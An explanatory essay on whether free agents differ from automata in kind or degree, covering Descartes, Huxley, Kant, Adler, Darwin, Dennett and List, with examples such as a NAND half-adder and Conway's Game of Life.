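# Automata and free agents: difference in kind or degree, and the charge of genetic fallacy

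## Automata, free agents and the dispute between them

An automaton is a self-moving system whose mechanism and inputs fix each of its steps. Clocks, thermostats and chess computers are standard examples. A free agent acts for its own goals, could have done otherwise in some relevant sense, and controls what it does. Most people consider adult humans free agents. Philosophers have argued since the seventeenth century about whether free agents differ from automata in degree or in kind. On the first view, a free agent is an automaton with more of the capacities that simpler automata already have, such as memory or the ability to compare options. On the second, it is a different kind of thing, and adding machinery to a clock could not make it a free agent.

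Much of the dispute depends on what counts as a decision, which is itself disputed. On the weakest definition, a process makes a decision when it evaluates several options and selects one. A chess computer meets this definition because it scores the available moves and plays the one with the highest score. Many philosophers require more, for instance that the chooser be conscious of the options or really be able to take another one.

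The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, starts from a common definition of free will as the capacity of rational agents to choose a course of action from among alternatives. Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. Compatibilists think people can have free will even if determinism is true. Incompatibilists disagree, so they must reject one or the other. In a survey of professional philosophers that List cites, almost 60 per cent called themselves compatibilists. A courtroom example shows the position's appeal. A judge who treats a premeditated crime differently from harm by a sleepwalker considers ordinary capacities for choice and control, not whether the criminal broke the laws of nature. A compatibilist sees no reason why people could not have those capacities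 in a deterministic world.

### From animal machines to conscious automata

The word "automaton" comes from the Greek for "self-moving". In the eighteenth century it called to mind clocks and mechanical figures, such as the flute player and the duck that Jacques de Vaucanson exhibited in Paris in the late 1730s. René Descartes (1596–1650) had already applied it to living bodies. He wrote that digestion, sleep, memory, appetite and the movements of the limbs follow from the arrangement of the body's organs, just as a clock's movements follow from its weights and wheels.

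The English biologist Thomas Henry Huxley's lecture *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874) traces how Descartes reasoned from the human body to animals. A man blinks when a friend jerks a hand towards his eyes, though he knows that the friend will not strike. A man who falls throws out his hands without reasoning about it. So the human body makes some well-adapted movements without help from the mind. Descartes thought that everything beasts do resembles these movements rather than the ones people make by thinking, so he saw no reason to credit beasts with any principle of motion beyond their organs. In his account, a sheep flees because light reflected from the wolf sets its nerves going. Human beings have the same machinery, but they differ from beasts in kind because they also have a soul, which steers the fluid that Descartes supposed to run through the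 nerves.

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716) called the human soul a spiritual automaton, a phrase Spinoza had used before him. He meant that each state of the soul follows from the one before by an inner law, with ideas in place of weights and wheels. In a thought experiment that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottfried Leibniz* summarises, he imagined walking into a mill and concluded that material things such as machines or brains cannot have mental states, so he did not think the mind was a material machine. Yet he thought the soul was free, and that its freedom sets people apart from animals. Christian Wolff, who built on Leibniz, held that motives make a choice certain but that the choice is still free, because the person could have taken the worse course if he had seen it as better.

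Immanuel Kant, in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), called this way of saving freedom a "wretched subterfuge". He argued that every event in time, including every action, follows necessarily from the past, which nobody has power over. So if people exist only in time, nobody is free at the moment of acting. This holds even if the causes lie inside the agent, since a projectile in flight and the hands of a clock also move without anything outside pushing them. It also holds if the causes are ideas, because ideas have earlier causes too. Such a will would have only the "freedom of a turnspit", a kitchen device that turns roasting meat by itself once wound up. *Spontaneity and Contingency* explains the passage through Kant's distinction between absolute and merely relative spontaneity, where a being has only the relative kind if it acts from an inner principle that an outside cause implanted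 in it.

Kant's complaint is thus about where the workings came from, and critics often call such reasoning a genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a thing by an origin that has no bearing on the question. Kant avoided the problem for humans by denying that time applies to things as they are in themselves. On this view, a theft was inevitable as an event in time, and an observer who understood the thief well enough could have calculated it like an eclipse. But the same thief, considered apart from time, gives himself his own law and could have refrained from stealing. Kant thought this view natural to human reason and admitted that he could not explain it.

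Huxley also cited experiments on frogs. Cutting a frog's spinal cord disconnects the hind part of its body from the brain. A man with a similar injury feels nothing below it, so Huxley inferred that the frog feels nothing there either. Yet if the experimenter puts acetic acid on the skin there, the frog rubs it off with the nearer foot, and if he holds that foot, the frog eventually uses the other. A frog that has lost only the front of its brain will starve rather than feed itself. But it swims when put in water, and if the hand it sits on slowly turns over, it climbs across the edge and settles on the back of the hand. Huxley thought such machinery might be enough for a frog's ordinary life. He also described a French sergeant with a head wound who, in recurring spells, showed no sign of pain from pins or electric shocks but still dressed, smoked, wrote a letter to his general and sang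 three songs to an imaginary audience.

Huxley disagreed with Descartes about animal consciousness. He thought animals were probably conscious, because complex things in nature have simpler forerunners and the lower animals have a less developed version of the part of the brain on which human consciousness depends. But he thought their consciousness has no more influence on their bodies than a steam-whistle has on a locomotive's machinery. He thought the same was true of people, and that the feeling of willing an act is a sign of the brain state that causes the act. "We are conscious automata", he concluded. He didn't think this threatened free will, because an agent is free when nothing prevents it from doing what it desires. A greyhound chasing a hare is free in this sense, unlike one on a leash, even though it is a machine in which light from the hare has produced both the desire and the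 chase. This is a compatibilist answer, and it relies on the kind of freedom that Kant had compared to a turnspit's.

Huxley concluded more from the frogs than they support. If the analogy with the injured man holds, they show that a nervous system can produce purposive movement without consciousness, but not that consciousness does nothing in an animal that has it.

William James, in *Are We Automata?* (1879), attacked the theory at this point. He noted that George Henry Lewes had reversed the inference, reasoning from the feeling at work in the human brain that the spinal cord must have some hidden feeling too. Neither inference could refute the other, so James looked for circumstantial evidence. He argued that consciousness has evolved slowly through the animal series, as useful organs do. It therefore presumably has a use, and it can have a use only if it has effects.

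James proposed that consciousness is useful because it steers a brain that would otherwise be erratic. A simple nervous centre responds to few stimuli, but reliably. A highly developed brain can respond to very slight differences in its surroundings, but it is so delicately balanced that, left to itself, it would act almost at random. James compared it to dice thrown forever on a table, and said that consciousness loads the dice by comparing the possibilities the brain supplies and using attention to strengthen one and suppress the rest. He pointed out that consciousness is most intense when we hesitate to act, as before a dangerous leap, and faintest in habitual action. Pleasure also tends to accompany what is good for an animal, which would be an odd coincidence if pleasure had no effects.

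James conceded that better knowledge of unstable brains might show that they act suitably on average without help from consciousness, and the argument would then lose its central premise. Even if the argument succeeded completely, it would show only that consciousness affects what people do. A conscious act of selection may itself have earlier causes, in which case Kant's objection applies to it too.

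### The argument from components

A simpler argument against decisions in machines starts from what machines consist of.

1. No component of an automaton decides anything.
2. A system none of whose components decides anything decides nothing.
3. So an automaton decides nothing.
4. People too consist of cells that decide nothing.
5. So people decide nothing.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. Step 5 follows from steps 2 and 4, provided step 4 means that people consist only of such cells. Steps 1 to 3 offer a quick way to dismiss thermostats and computers, but step 5 also relies on step 2, so nobody can use step 2 against machines and then drop it for people. Step 1 is hard to fault, since a cog or a transistor changes state when something acts on it and makes no comparisons. The remaining responses are to accept the conclusion, reject step 4, or reject step 2.

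The Stanford neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, who wrote *Determined* (2023), comes closest among recent writers to accepting the conclusion. He describes people as "nothing more or less than the cumulative biological and environmental luck" that brought them to the present. He challenges believers in free will to find a neuron whose firing owed nothing to other neurons, hunger, stress or the past. He doesn't think organisation changes the matter, because simple parts still do simple things inside a complex whole. *More Determined Than Scientific?* (2025), a critique that quotes these passages, objects that no event in a living body could meet the challenge, so Sapolsky has defined free will out of existence before looking for it. This is a fair objection to the neuron challenge, since compatibilists never claimed that any neuron fires without a cause. It is less effective against the remark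 about luck, which restates Kant's complaint in biological terms, because nobody chose the genes and upbringing that shaped their choices.

Denying free will is also a weaker claim than step 5. A sceptic can grant that people compare options and select one, which is a decision in the thin sense, and still deny that the selection is up to them. Economists, historians and ordinary people explain conduct by supposing that somebody faced several options and chose one for intelligible reasons. List points out that if they accepted step 5, they would have to replace all such explanations with the kind physicists give for the motion of planets or the diffusion of heat.

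Descartes rejected step 4, as did Kant in his own way. Both held that a person is more than the mechanism. A modern version of this view need not involve a soul. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a standard theory, on which an action is intentional if the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. It also describes a rival theory, on which agents have a power to initiate action that does not reduce to such causes. An agent with this power could act spontaneously, for no reason and with no prior intention. If people have this power and automata lack it, the two differ in kind.

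Daniel Dennett, the American philosopher, stated the difficulty for all such views in *Freedom Evolves* (2003), in a passage that List quotes. A human being consists of roughly a hundred trillion cells, and each cell is a mindless mechanism. Dennett wrote that research on evolution and the brain has made it ever harder to believe in anything beyond these cells: "We are each made of mindless robots and nothing else". Anyone who rejects step 4 must therefore explain what the extra thing is and where it acts, and physiologists who trace a movement back through muscle and nerve keep finding more cells. Huxley's frogs make the explanation harder still, because their remaining nerves and muscles did things that one might have thought required a guiding mind. Kant's version avoids the difficulty, because no dissection could reveal something that stands outside time, but for the same reason no observation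 could support it.

Dennett and List accept step 4 and reject step 2. A whole often has properties that its parts lack, and inferring that it lacks a property merely because its parts do is the fallacy of composition. List argues this using levels of description, which are vocabularies for describing a system in more or less detail. An engineer can describe a computer as electricity flowing through microchips or as a machine running a particular program. A neuroscientist can describe a voter's neurons, while a political scientist describes the same person's preferences among political parties. A correct description at the lower level does not make the higher one incorrect. If "decides" belongs to the higher-level vocabulary, we should not expect to find it in a description of cells.

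Dennett's test for using the higher vocabulary is the intentional stance, in which an observer treats a system as rational, credits it with beliefs and desires, and predicts its behavior on that basis. For Dennett, anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is by definition an intentional system. List finds this too dependent on the observer. He takes the success of such explanations as evidence that a system really has the capacities they attribute to it, much as physicists take the success of gravitational explanations as evidence that gravity exists.

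Rejecting step 2 is the usual basis for saying that people and automata differ in degree. If organised mindless cells can produce a chooser, then other organised systems with mindless parts are candidates too, and some may have more of the relevant organisation than others. List argues that anyone who grants free will to people, who are made of mindless cells, cannot deny it to a computer system merely because it is mechanical. A candidate may still fail, because a whole can have a property its parts lack and still be unable to decide anything. A pile of sand, for example, has a slope, which no grain has, but it cannot make decisions. Without step 2, the argument gives no reason to believe step 3, though step 3 may still be true of some or all automata.

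## What it means to differ in kind or in degree

Two people can agree that a chess computer and a chess player both consist of mindless parts and still disagree about whether the two differ in kind, often because they mean different things by "kind". Ice and water differ in kind in the sense that only water flows, but a little heat turns ice into water. Descartes meant something much stronger when he said that people differ in kind from beasts, because he thought no amount of extra machinery would give a beast a soul.

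The American philosopher Mortimer Adler separated these senses in his book *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (1967) and in several lectures from the same period. He asked how humans differ from other animals and from machines, but his definitions apply to any two things.

### Adler's scheme

Two things differ in degree when both have some property and one has more of it. Two runways differ in degree if one is longer. A third runway could always have a length between theirs.

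Sometimes intermediates between two things are possible but happen to be missing. Adler called the result an apparent difference in kind and, in *The continuity of nature, part 1* (1966), illustrated it with the colours of the spectrum. If someone blacks out a few bands, the remaining colours look like separate kinds, but they form a continuous series again once the black bands are removed.

Two things really differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks completely and no intermediate is possible. A triangle, for example, has angles and a circle has none. One such property is enough, and finding more only makes us surer. The two things may still differ in degree in other respects, so a long list of similarities between people and apes does not show that they are the same in kind.

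Adler called a real difference in kind superficial if an underlying difference in degree explains it. For example, ice, water and steam have different properties because their molecules move at different speeds, and each changes into the next at a critical threshold. Judith Economos of the RAND Corporation put the definition into symbols in *Identity and "The Difference"* (1968), a paper on Adler's book. Suppose *x* has a property Q that *y* lacks, and let *p* be a quantity that comes in degrees, with a threshold N. In a slightly simplified version of her definition, the difference is superficial if *p*(*x*) ≥ N and *p*(*y*) < N, and this fact explains why only *x* has Q.

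A difference in kind is radical if no threshold in an underlying quantity fully explains it. The quantity may still be necessary. Adler thought, for example, that conceptual thought requires a large enough brain but may also require something immaterial. He had no sure example of a radical difference elsewhere in nature, and he admitted in *Intellect* (reprinted in 2020) that for any case he could think of, someone would probably find an underlying difference in degree. A radical difference between people and animals would then be the only break in the continuity of nature. Defenders of the radical view therefore cannot support it by pointing to similar cases elsewhere, though this doesn't refute it.

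Economos found that Adler's definitions cover more cases than his examples suggest. A circle could not have had angles, but the definitions also make a man with two arms differ in kind from a man with one, who could easily have had two. The definition of a radical difference, as stated, is also too broad. Every physical object has a position in space and time that no other object has, so each would differ radically from every other. Adler needed to say which properties count. Economos also noted that a collection of molecules has a temperature and a single molecule has none, because the concept of temperature does not apply to one molecule. Some differences in kind may therefore depend on the vocabulary we use, which is close to List's point about levels of description.

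Machines raise another difficulty, because an engineer can give a device a new capacity by adding a part, such as a memory, instead of increasing some quantity until it passes a threshold. Adler came near this problem when he asked whether a brain area found only in humans would make the human difference radical, but he said he was not prepared to answer. His example was Broca's area, which is involved in speech. Anatomists have since found counterparts in apes and monkeys. If any new part makes a difference radical, radical differences are common and nobody needs a soul to explain them. It is more useful to call a difference superficial whenever ordinary parts, in some number and arrangement, fully explain it. This usage also fits Adler's main argument, which was about whether the brain is sufficient for conceptual thought.

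On this reading, Descartes and Kant thought that people differ radically from automata. Huxley and List don't, but they can still accept a superficial difference in kind, because a complex enough system may have capacities that simple ones lack altogether. Two people may therefore disagree only about words when one says the difference is "in kind", meaning that there is a threshold, and the other says it is "in degree".

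Adler thought an experiment could settle which sort of difference separates people from the rest of nature. Descartes had challenged his opponents to build a machine that could converse as people do. Alan Turing later proposed a version in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In his August 1967 lecture *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes*, Adler accepted that a machine that passed would prove that matter can think, and so that the human difference is only superficial. Repeated failure would merely make a radical difference more likely. He expected an answer within 50 to 150 years. Language models now hold this sort of conversation, so by Adler's rule the difference is superficial. By accepting the test, he gave up the objection that a fluent talker may have no concepts.

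He also believed that people would have no free choice if the difference were superficial, because he thought free choice requires an immaterial cause. Compatibilists reject this premise, so they can say that people differ from clocks only superficially and still have free will.

### Darwin's claim and "Darwin's mistake"

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin wrote that the difference in mind between humans and the higher animals is "certainly one of degree and not of kind", a sentence quoted in *Anti-anthropomorphism and Its Limits*. But he admitted that the difference would remain "immense" even if people had improved an ape as much as they have improved the dog over the wolf, a passage the psychologist Derek Penn quotes in the slides for *why are we so odd* (2011).

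In *The continuity of nature, part 2*, Adler reconstructs how Darwin reached this view. Darwin compared living people with living animals rather than using the few early human fossils then known. He argued that animals have the beginnings of communication and even of general concepts, and concluded that their minds differ from human minds only in degree. He then used this conclusion to support his theory that humans and apes have a common ancestor. The reverse inference, from common ancestry to a difference only in degree, would be weaker, because a gradual process can carry a brain past a threshold. Christina Elmore distinguishes the claim in Darwin's book that human and animal minds are continuous from his claim that, if they were not, natural selection could not have produced the human mind.

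Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, reject the first claim without accepting the second. They agree that animals are good at perceiving relations, such as whether two shapes look alike, but argue that only humans can reason about the relations themselves and compare them by the roles things play in them. A preschool child understands that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although a nest looks nothing like a doghouse. They think this ability partly explains language, logic, and people's habit of explaining events by causes nobody can see, such as forces or other people's beliefs.

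Some animals seem to pass tests of the ability. In one test, the animal sees a pair of identical objects, AA, and has to choose BB over CD. If it sees two different objects, EF, it has to choose GH over JJ. Chimpanzees, orangutans and a gorilla have managed this, and baboons and pigeons have managed versions with larger groups of objects. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal could succeed without any concept of sameness, by estimating how varied the first display is and picking the display with similar variety.

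They cite an experiment by Joël Fagot and colleagues that points to this strategy. Two baboons and two people learned the task with displays of sixteen icons, either all alike or all different. When the experimenters cut the sample from sixteen icons to two, the people did about as well as before. So did the baboons when the icons were the same, but they fell to chance when the icons were different. Shannon entropy, a standard measure of variety, accounts for this pattern. It is 0 bits for any number of identical icons, 4 bits for sixteen different icons, and only 1 bit for two different icons. An animal that goes only by variety would therefore find the small "different" display much harder to tell from a "same" display.

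This is good evidence about how two baboons solved one task, but weaker evidence that animals in general lack the human ability. Penn and colleagues' reasoning resembles the psychologist Lloyd Morgan's rule that nobody should explain an animal's behavior by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. The rule is a guide to which explanation to prefer, but an animal that can solve a problem in a simple way might also have a more complex ability that the problem does not require. Penn and colleagues think they have more support than this rule, because they see the same pattern across many species and kinds of task.

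Most of the researchers who published comments on the article strongly disagreed with it, according to Bownds (2008) in *Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds*. Several cited dolphins and birds that handle relations flexibly. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, pointed out that nobody yet knows which early experiences lead children to relational thought, and that animals might do better if they had the same experiences. Lupyan, in *Taking symbols for granted*, asked whether the gap comes from external systems of symbols, in which case it would depend less on the brain people are born with. Penn and colleagues had argued that language or culture alone cannot explain the gap. *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008) attributes it to the extinction of all our close relatives, which would make it an apparent difference in kind,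 like the blacked-out spectrum. But extinction only explains why we cannot observe the intermediates, not whether their ability to reason about relations grew little by little or appeared once their brains passed some threshold.

Penn and colleagues are also less opposed to Darwin than their title suggests. They describe the gap as a difference in how closely minds approximate a physical symbol system, one that manipulates structured symbols according to rules. They accept that evolution has no unbridgeable gaps and suggest how the new ability could have grown out of older mechanisms. In Adler's terms, they defend a superficial difference in kind.

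### Gradual series and sharp breaks

Some people argue that two things cannot differ in kind if a continuous series of intermediates connects them. This argument resembles the ancient paradox of the heap.

1. One grain of sand is not a heap.
2. Adding a single grain never turns something that is not a heap into a heap.
3. So no number of grains makes a heap.

The conclusion is plainly false. Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the argument, but few would deny that heaps exist because of it. Darwin considered a similar series, the descent of modern humans from an apelike creature. He wrote that nobody could fix the point at which the term "man" should first apply, but that this was "a matter of very little importance". He was right in that we can tell a human from an ape without knowing where the line falls.

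Whether the series rules out a difference in kind depends on what changes gradually. If only an underlying quantity does, the series doesn't rule one out, because the temperature of ice can rise smoothly until the ice melts. If the property itself comes in degrees, as baldness does, the difference is one of degree by Adler's definition, even though some people are clearly bald and others clearly aren't. A gradual route between two states also doesn't rule out a sharp boundary on another route. Water in a kettle boils abruptly, but at pressures above about 220 atmospheres, heated liquid water can gradually become as thin as a gas without boiling.

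In *Freedom Evolves*, Dennett used an argument about mammals to apply the point to free will. According to the argument, every mammal has a mammal for a mother, and there must have been a first mammal because there have been only finitely many. But the first mammal's mother would also have been a mammal, so there could not have been any mammals. The argument fails because mammals evolved gradually from reptile-like ancestors, and no particular birth marked the change. Dennett thought that free choices likewise need no first free choice from which the others inherit their freedom.

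Dennett uses the word "sorta" for the creatures in the middle, as he explained in *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013). A chess computer, for example, sorta wants to protect its queen. The word lets us describe a system's behavior in terms of beliefs and aims while admitting that the system lacks much of what people have. This is convenient for engineers and biologists, who would otherwise have to either call a simple mechanism a thinker or avoid mentioning what it is for. But "sorta" doesn't specify what is missing or how much, so a thermostat and a dog may both sorta want to be warm despite their differences.

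The opposite mistake is to infer a radical difference in kind from a sharp difference in behavior. Suppose the pass mark in an exam is 50. A student with 49 fails and one with 50 passes, although they know almost the same amount. Similarly, the baboons' results fell to chance when the variety in the display became too small for them to notice. Adler listed many things that he thought only humans do, such as building machines, making laws and painting pictures, but he conceded that the difference would still be superficial if degrees of brain complexity explained all of them.

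### More than one scale

If agency comes in degrees, there must be something that agents have more or less of. In *Agency as Internal Control*, the biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock propose that it is internal control. They start from systems in which something large guides something smaller inside it, as light from the sky guides a dung beetle away from a dung pile. On their view, a system is an agent to the extent that the guiding happens inside the system itself. A swimmer whom a current drags out to sea has little agency over that movement. A swimmer who heads the same way to escape noisy children has more, because the swimmer's own wants direct the muscles.

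Babcock and McShea do not think determinism threatens agency of this sort. Following Dennett, they say one thing controls another if changes in the first reliably show up as changes in the second. In a deterministic world, a person who throws dice determines how they land but does not control the result. If the person could control the dice, that control would be real even if every step had an earlier cause.

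Babcock and McShea measure agency by how many levels of guidance are nested inside one another and how many such systems run side by side. A falling rock has almost no internal guidance. A bacterium has a little, which controls the flagellum it swims with. A dung beetle has more levels, as well as separate systems for steering round obstacles and for finding food and mates. Humans have far more of both. Babcock and McShea call this complexity a rough guide to agency, since a complex system can still control itself poorly.

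On Babcock and McShea's account, a hurricane has a small amount of agency because its rotation guides the formation of its eye. A bacterium has more agency when there is no food nearby to guide it, even though it then wanders aimlessly and starves. Babcock and McShea accept these results and say that organisms do best with a moderate amount of agency. But the results show that they are measuring independence from outside guidance, which is only part of what most people mean by free agency. People usually think that someone who notices a danger and avoids it is exercising free will, not giving up part of it.

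The philosopher Alex Kaiserman's 2021 account of degrees of free will is closer to this ordinary idea. It holds that an act is free to the extent that it results from reasons for doing it and from the absence of reasons against it. Suppose two people eat a slice of cake because they want cake. The first would have stopped on learning that the cake was poisoned, but the second would have eaten it anyway because of a disorder. The absence of poison partly caused the first person to eat but played no part in the second person's act, so the first act was freer. An addict who takes a drug partly from craving and partly because there is no important reason not to acts less freely than the first person but more freely than the second.

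Kaiserman's scale applies to single acts, so a person can be high on it in the morning and low in the evening. Babcock and McShea's scale depends much more on how a system is built. An addict can be low on Kaiserman's scale but high on Babcock and McShea's, since an addict has as many layers of internal guidance as anyone else.

The same thing happens with simpler scales. The table ranks five systems from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest) on three abilities that matter for agency. The rankings are rough, and equal numbers are ties.

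| System | Comparing many options before acting | Coping with varied situations | Changing its own aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chess computer | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Wasp | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Dog | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Adult human | 4 | 5 | 5 |

A chess computer can examine millions of positions before a move, which no animal can do, but it can only play chess and cannot decide to stop trying to win. A wasp can switch between flying, hunting and building, but its behaviour can be rigid. The digger wasp *Sphex* leaves a paralysed cricket at the mouth of its burrow while it checks inside. If an experimenter keeps moving the cricket a few inches away, the wasp may drag it back and check again many times, though some wasps give up the routine after a few rounds. A dog can learn to give up a chase when its owner calls, and an adult human can abandon a lifelong ambition after thinking about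 it.

The adult ranks above the dog in every column, the dog above the wasp, and the wasp above the thermostat. The chess computer doesn't fit this order. It ranks above all the animals in the first column and below them in the others, so it is neither more nor less of an agent than a wasp overall. Adding up the ranks doesn't help, because the result depends on how much each ability counts. With equal weights, the chess computer and the wasp both score 8. If the first column counts double, the chess computer scores 13 and the wasp 10. If the second counts double, the wasp scores 11 and the chess computer 10. Ranking agents in a single order therefore requires a reason for choosing one set of weights, and that reason can't be found in the systems themselves.

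The columns also show why two systems can differ both in kind and in degree. The chess computer and the dog both compare options, so they differ in degree in that respect. If the dog can change its aims and the computer cannot do so at all, they differ in kind in that respect. This difference in kind is superficial if an engineer could remove it by adding the right machinery to the computer, and radical if no machinery would be enough.

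## What an account of the parts leaves open about the whole

The argument from components relies on its second step, that if no component of a system decides anything, the system decides nothing. Inferring from parts to a whole sometimes works and sometimes doesn't. If every part of a desk is wooden, the desk is wooden. But people are easy to see with the naked eye even though their cells are too small to see.

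Inferring that people are invisible because their cells are would be a fallacy of composition, since it credits a whole with a property merely because its parts have it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every member of a team is an excellent researcher, but the team may not be excellent because its members may be unable to work together. Palomar College's teaching page *Distributive Fallacy* says the inference goes wrong when a property depends on how the parts interact. A carburettor in perfect order may be useless in the wrong car. The Fallacy Files, a reference site on bad arguments, borrows the philosopher Nelson Goodman's term "expansive" for a property that a whole must have if all its parts have it. Being visible is expansive, but being invisible is not. Step 2 amounts to the claim that the property of deciding nothing is expansive.

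An ambiguity can make the step look safer than it is. *Ubiquity, Ambiguity, And Metarationality* (2014) illustrates it with traffic. A bus uses more petrol than a car, but all buses together don't necessarily use more than all cars together. Similarly, "the components decide nothing" can mean that no single component decides, or that the components don't decide together. On the second reading, step 2 is trivially true, because the components working together are the system. But then step 1 is already the claim that automata decide nothing, which the argument was supposed to prove.

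### A circuit that adds

A small electronic circuit shows that a whole can do something that none of its parts does. A NAND gate has two inputs and one output, each of which is either 0 or 1. The output is 0 if both inputs are 1, and otherwise it is 1. Five of these gates can form a half-adder, which adds two binary digits, A and B:

- Gate 1 receives A and B.
- Gate 2 receives A and the output of gate 1.
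- Gate 3 receives B and the output of gate 1.
- Gate 4 receives the outputs of gates 2 and 3, and produces the sum digit.
- Gate 5 receives the output of gate 1 at both its inputs, and produces the carry digit.

| A | B | Gate 1 | Gate 2 | Gate 3 | Gate 4 (sum) | Gate 5 (carry) | Carry and sum together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 00, or zero |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 01, or one |
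| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 01, or one |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10, or two |

The circuit always gives the correct total of two binary digits. No single gate in it can add them, because two binary digits have three possible totals and a gate's output has only two values. So a system can add even if none of its components can. Whether it adds depends on how its components are connected. If the same five gates are connected in a row, with both inputs of each gate joined to the output of the one before, the row only turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0.

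There is some truth in the objection that the circuit only changes voltages and that people do the adding when they interpret the results. Engineers usually let the higher voltage stand for 1. If they let the lower voltage stand for 1 instead, the same circuit would give one as the total of zero and zero.

The philosopher Larry Hauser (1993), in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing*, argues that calculators really do calculate. Critics usually say that real calculation requires something more, such as consciousness or autonomy. Hauser replies that these requirements either exclude people too or can't be verified in anyone but oneself. He also suggests that a calculator could count its own key presses, which would connect its numerals to things in the world. A bare half-adder has no such connection, so this reply does little to show that it calculates.

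But the case against inferring from parts to wholes doesn't depend on this dispute. The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, gives the example of an electronic oscillator. A coil, a capacitor, a resistor and a voltage source, connected in the right way, produce a current that swings back and forth. None of the components does this alone, and the current swings regardless of how anyone interprets it.

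### When a whole is only a sum

Wimsatt also asked when a property of a whole really is nothing more than the sum of what its parts contribute. He gave four conditions:

1. Rearranging the parts, or swapping them for equivalent ones, leaves the property unchanged.
2. Adding or removing parts changes only the amount of the property.
3. Taking the system apart and putting it back together in different groups leaves the property unchanged.
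4. The parts do not help or hinder one another in producing the property.

Mass meets all four conditions. A stack of ten two-kilogram bricks has a mass of twenty kilograms in any order, and weighing the bricks in two batches and adding the results gives the same total. Few other properties meet all four. Volume fails because salt dissolved in water takes up less room than the salt and the water did separately. The four subunits of a haemoglobin molecule take up and release oxygen more efficiently together than they would apart, which violates the fourth condition.

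Wimsatt warns that a property often looks like a sum or product only because someone has simplified the case. If three ideal amplifiers in a row multiply a signal by 2, 3 and 5, the signal comes out 30 times as strong, whatever their order. Real amplifiers have limits, so their order can matter. Suppose one doubles a signal, and another multiplies it by five but cannot put out more than 10 volts. A 3-volt signal comes out at 20 volts if the limited amplifier is first, and at 10 volts if it is second.

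Decision-making fails these conditions badly. In a chess computer, one part scores the possible moves and another selects one. If an engineer puts the selecting part first, it has no scores to use. If the engineer removes the selecting part, the machine plays no move at all, rather than deciding slightly less. The scores affect the move only because the selecting part responds to what the scoring part produces.

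Even a simple selection can fail the condition about regrouping. Suppose nine smoke sensors control an alarm, which rings if most of them detect smoke. Four sensors detect smoke, so the alarm stays silent. An engineer then divides the same sensors into three groups of three and makes the alarm ring if most of the sensors in at least two groups detect smoke. If the four sensors that detect smoke are split evenly between two groups, the alarm rings. The selection between ringing and silence is therefore not a mere sum, although the number of sensors that detect smoke is.

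Scientists often call a property emergent when it depends on how the parts fit together. Wimsatt (1997) points out in *Aggregativity* that a property can be emergent in this sense and still be fully explained in terms of the parts. An engineer, for example, can calculate an oscillator's frequency from its components and how they connect. So someone can say that decisions emerge from mindless parts without believing in anything beyond the parts and their organisation.

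### What the parts settle

People sometimes make this point by saying that the parts do not settle what the whole does. That can mean at least three things:

- The parts do not fix the behaviour of the whole unless we also specify their arrangement.
- Even the parts, their arrangement and their starting state together do not fix it.
- These things do fix it, but nobody can work it out without running the system.

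The arrangement of parts matters, as the half-adder shows. In *Neuroscience, Explanation, and the Problem of Free Will*, the neuroscientist William Newsome observes that a computer can break a complex signal into simple waves and a bucket of transistors cannot. He concludes that physics constrains what a system does but does not determine it. This is true if "physics" means the general laws that transistors obey, since those laws allow many different circuits, but it is false of a deterministic computer if "physics" includes the position and state of every transistor.

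By definition, a deterministic machine's parts, their arrangement and their starting state fix everything it will do, given its inputs. Brains may be different. Newsome notes that the timing of signals from neurons is partly random, and if that randomness is real chance, the parts fix only the probabilities of what a person will do. But chance in the neurons doesn't give the person as a whole any extra control. The claim that the parts fix everything is also the first premise of the exclusion argument, whose conclusion is that the whole has no effects of its own.

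People often confuse these claims when they argue about reduction. The philosopher Richard Polt wrote that thinking may be more than information processing, and that we cannot understand the whole in terms of the part. The biologist Jerry Coyne replied in *Is reductionism wrong?* (Why Evolution Is True, 2012) that minds may still reduce to interactions among their parts, even if nobody can yet understand them that way. Both could be right, because Polt's remark is about what people can understand and Coyne's is about what the parts determine.

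The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which became widely known in 1970, shows how much an account of the parts can differ from an account of the whole. It takes place on an endless grid of square cells, each either alive or dead. Each cell has eight neighbours, and all the cells change at once by the same rules. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive. Every other cell is dead at the next step. A row of three live cells becomes a column of three, because the two end cells die and the cells above and below the middle one come alive. At the next step it becomes a row again.

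Some other patterns are just as easy to predict. A glider is a group of five live cells that reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps, so after 400 steps on an otherwise empty grid it will have moved 100 squares. No cell moves, so movement is another thing that only the whole does. But the R-pentomino, which also starts with five live cells, changes unpredictably for 1,103 steps before it settles down, and people discovered this by running it. Conway guessed that no finite pattern could keep growing forever. Bill Gosper's team at MIT proved him wrong within months by finding a pattern that emits an endless stream of gliders.

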